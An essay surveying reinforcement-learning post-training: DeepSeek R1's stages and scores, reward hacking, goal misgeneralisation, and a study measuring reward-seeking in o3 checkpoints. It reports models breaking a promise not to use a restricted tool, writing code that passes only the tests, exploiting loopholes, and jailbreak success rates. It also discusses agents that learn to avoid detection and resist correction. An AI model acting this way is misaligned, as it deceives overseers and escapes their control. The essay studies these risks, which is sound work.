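1. *Demonstrations.* The model imitated thousands of readable worked solutions. R1-Zero had written many of the originals, which people and another model then rewrote in a more natural style.
2. *Task reward.* This stage added a small reward for keeping the reasoning in one language.
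3. *More demonstrations.* DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems, with solutions that the second-stage model had written and that had passed a check.
4. *Task and preference rewards.* This stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the preference rewards applied only in the last 400.

The table shows scores at each point, in percent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a reference model.

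| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (task reward only) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 after stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 after stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 after stage 4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The model had most of its mathematical skill before any preference reward was applied. The last stage added less than two points on AIME and 25 points on AlpacaEval. That stage mixed several rewards, so the table can't show how much of the AlpacaEval gain came from preferences.

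DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rather than people, judged the 66,000 pairs of answers used to train the reward model for helpfulness. Its instructions followed the format of ArenaHard, a test on which R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 in the last stage of training. Part of that rise may come from R1 learning to produce answers that this style of judge rates highly.

Guo and colleagues kept the preference stage short because longer training led to reward hacking. The helpfulness score continued to rise while the model got worse at competitive programming. For the same reason, they had avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems.

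Guo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for using one language, a rare case of a developer measuring how a signal that people wanted for reasons other than accuracy affects performance. The reward equals the share of words in the right language, so a model could get all of it by writing nonsense in English. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, but with it the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same and coding scores fell slightly. The loss in performance was small, but the model was also learning maths from the task reward throughout.

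R1 was weaker on safety, although the last stage of its training also used a second reward model, trained on 106,000 examples labelled safe or unsafe. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of DeepSeek's test questions, compared with 17.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. When the questions came with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. An external filter reduced R1's rates to 8.5% without jailbreaks and 4.3% with them. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the task reward alone, but the brief safety stage clearly didn't close it.

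### Why the order proves little

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, interprets R1's training record as evidence that alignment signals have to wait until a model is competent. It describes preference rewards as feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

Guo and colleagues give other reasons. They added the first demonstrations mainly to make the product pleasant to use, and they limited the preference rewards because of reward hacking. They don't report a run with the preference rewards first, so we can't tell from their record what that order would have produced.

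Other developers use a different order. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) puts preference tuning before task reward. In Verma's summary, demonstrations teach a model form, preferences teach it taste, and checkable rewards teach it judgement.

Anthropic also uses written principles in training its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, mostly explains why a model should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. An explanation can only help a learner that already understands language, so this approach needs pretraining first, but not necessarily a task reward.

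*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) explains that the developers of the open model Olmo 3 documented its training thoroughly and released versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Anyone can therefore measure what that stage changed, though not what a different order of training stages would have produced.

No developer has reported training a frontier model on alignment signals alone. All these recipes start with pretraining, which supplies so much skill that the later stages provide little evidence of what a signal could teach an untrained model. The records do show that developers find task rewards useful and rarely use them alone.

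Verma's failed runs suggest one reason, which is that rewards for conduct can sometimes keep training on a task from breaking down. A search agent rewarded only for matching the correct answer eventually collapsed, while one with a five-part reward kept working. Without rewards for good behaviour, the agent also flooded its tools with calls. In another run, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. These were small models trained on one or a few graphics processors, so larger runs may fail differently.

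### A coin at the end of the level

A task reward can also succeed completely in training and still leave the learner with the wrong goal, a problem known as *goal misgeneralisation*. In a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned a reward for reaching a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Such an agent runs past the coin if it is somewhere else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use this experiment to introduce their own work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

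The reward was accurate and varied a lot between good and bad play, and the agent was competent. But a policy of running right earned the same reward as a policy of finding the coin on every training level, so no update could favour one over the other.

Moving the coin occasionally would help, though perhaps slowly. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the end in 2% of levels, and only a coin-seeking policy collects it there. That policy's average reward is then 0.02 higher than that of a policy that always goes to the end. If a one-weight policy chooses between the two and starts with a 10% chance of seeking the coin, it takes about 660 units of training time to reach a 50% chance, compared with 13 if the coin were never at the end.

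### Models that follow the grader

A language model can also learn to pursue high scores from its *grader*, the process that evaluates its answers. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In training, such a model looks just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

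Telling a model in the prompt what the grader likes is a poor test, because capable models often notice that it is a test. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the researchers change the model's beliefs by further training instead. They make two copies of the model and train each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy's documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two. Both copies then take the same test, and the measure is

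grader gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the grader opposes it).

The leadership always wants the opposite of what the grader wants, so a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke this promise.

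| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before the extra documents, so the documents changed its behaviour mostly in the good direction, by making it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This is still worrying, because that honesty might disappear if the model came to believe nobody was grading it.

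The gap also grew on average across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotes, though the size of the trend varied from test to test. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. The training seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

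To check the measure, the researchers applied it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the gap rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it. The gap rose far less for a second model, which Redwood also thought had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

The honesty results compare two points in a single training run, and the effect may not be general. In a course project, vigji tried to reproduce it with the released versions of one model, Olmo 3, and did not find it. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or the effect may depend on something particular to o3. Either way, reinforcement learning on checkable answers doesn't always make a model a reward-seeker.

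Cheating is easier to observe. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put language models in four games with built-in loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely write code that works only for the test cases. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

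### Varied training and general strategies

The standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to vary the training environment. If the coin appears in different places in the level, for example, an agent can't succeed by always running right. This doesn't work on a model that pursues its score, because working out what the grader rewards earns a high reward however the environment varies.

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

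A crude calculation shows why. Suppose training consists of 100 rewarded updates spread evenly over ten environments, and each update multiplies the odds of the strategy it rewards by 1.1. A habit that works in only one environment gets ten of those updates, which multiply its odds by 2.6. A strategy that works everywhere can get all 100, which multiply its odds by about 13,800, so it could start about 5,000 times rarer than the habit and still catch up. This assumes that an improvement in one environment carries over fully to the others, and it ignores the fact that a rare strategy is hardly ever tried.

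*Physics of RL* gets a similar result from a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate, however rare it is at the start. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line.

Testing such arguments on real models requires a way to measure what training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common.

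Any general strategy has the same advantage, though, including sincerely trying to do what the user wants. Reward-seeking has an advantage over that strategy only where the grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Developers can reduce this advantage by fixing their graders, or by using *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that a particular exploit is allowed, so that using it isn't disobedient. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that models will come to value success in training for its own sake, and that reward-seeking is only one of several forms this could take.

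### Can a reward produce the intended goal?

Steven Byrnes, a critic of Turner's essay on reward, doubts that a single reward will be enough to give a learner the right goals. He made part of this case in *Reward Is Not Enough*, a reply to a paper by David Silver, Richard Sutton and two colleagues that argued the opposite.

One of his examples is a young bird learning its song. The bird also decides how to spend its time, so if it is rewarded for singing well, practice is least rewarding when it sings badly and most needs to practise. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, since a bird that improves slowly would still find practice unrewarding. Real birds, he writes, solve it with two signals. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, while the part that chooses activities gets more reward for practising when the singing is bad.

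Another example concerns perception. A man on a camping trip hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If that bad experience adjusted his whole brain to make such experiences rarer, he might learn not to camp there, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognising spiders. Byrnes concludes that perception needs its own training signal, based on prediction. Silver and his colleagues could answer that a system with several signals is still reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that as a matter of definition, but doesn't think it is what their paper claimed.

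Byrnes has since made a stronger argument about future agents that learn almost everything from reward. A penalty for lying applies only when the grader detects the lie, so it trains an agent not to get caught. Such an agent can learn what people want without wanting it, just as a hunter can understand an animal without caring about it. He expects these agents to act kindly when it benefits them but not to care about people, unless someone finds a reward that makes them value kindness for its own sake. He thinks that such a reward probably exists, partly because some people have good values, but that nobody knows what it is.

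Silver and Sutton have proposed letting feedback from users continually adjust the reward, which resembles the two-level method of Gupta and colleagues. Byrnes replies that choosing between rewards can't help if all the available ones lead to dangerous behaviour. Another critic suggested that people care about the real world because of evolution and culture, so an artificial agent would also have to get its concern for others from something other than its own rewards, such as imitation. Others think Byrnes's conclusions are too strong. One pointed out that a sneaky plan is rewarded in training only if it succeeds within the period training covers, which is currently short, so such agents might scheme but won't necessarily do so.

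He makes a partial exception for today's language models, because they get most of their tendencies from human writing. In 2025 he guessed that o3's dishonesty came from a minor fault in its training that companies would soon correct with ordinary feedback. The results of Højmark and colleagues don't settle whether he was right, because they tested versions without safety training. But the results suggest that if a model already acts on its beliefs about the grader, later honesty training may mainly teach it that graders now reward honesty.

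The timing of alignment training may matter for reasons other than competence. Byrnes argues that a learner that starts from nothing can't at first be given a goal like "help this person", because it has no concept of a person. But if its designers wait too long, it may be capable enough to undermine their attempts to correct it. He calls the dangerous period that starts when it gains this ability the Fraught Valley. The period ends if the learner comes to understand and endorse the way it is built. Byrnes wants to make it as short as possible, or remove it.

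Pretrained language models already have the relevant concepts, so developers could try to shape the models' goals before heavy training on tasks. The research group Geodesic studies this approach by examining how the traits a model gets from pretraining and early demonstrations affect later reinforcement learning. In its toy model, traits that are already common tend to gain the most. The same dynamic makes rare skills slow to learn, but here it could help developers.
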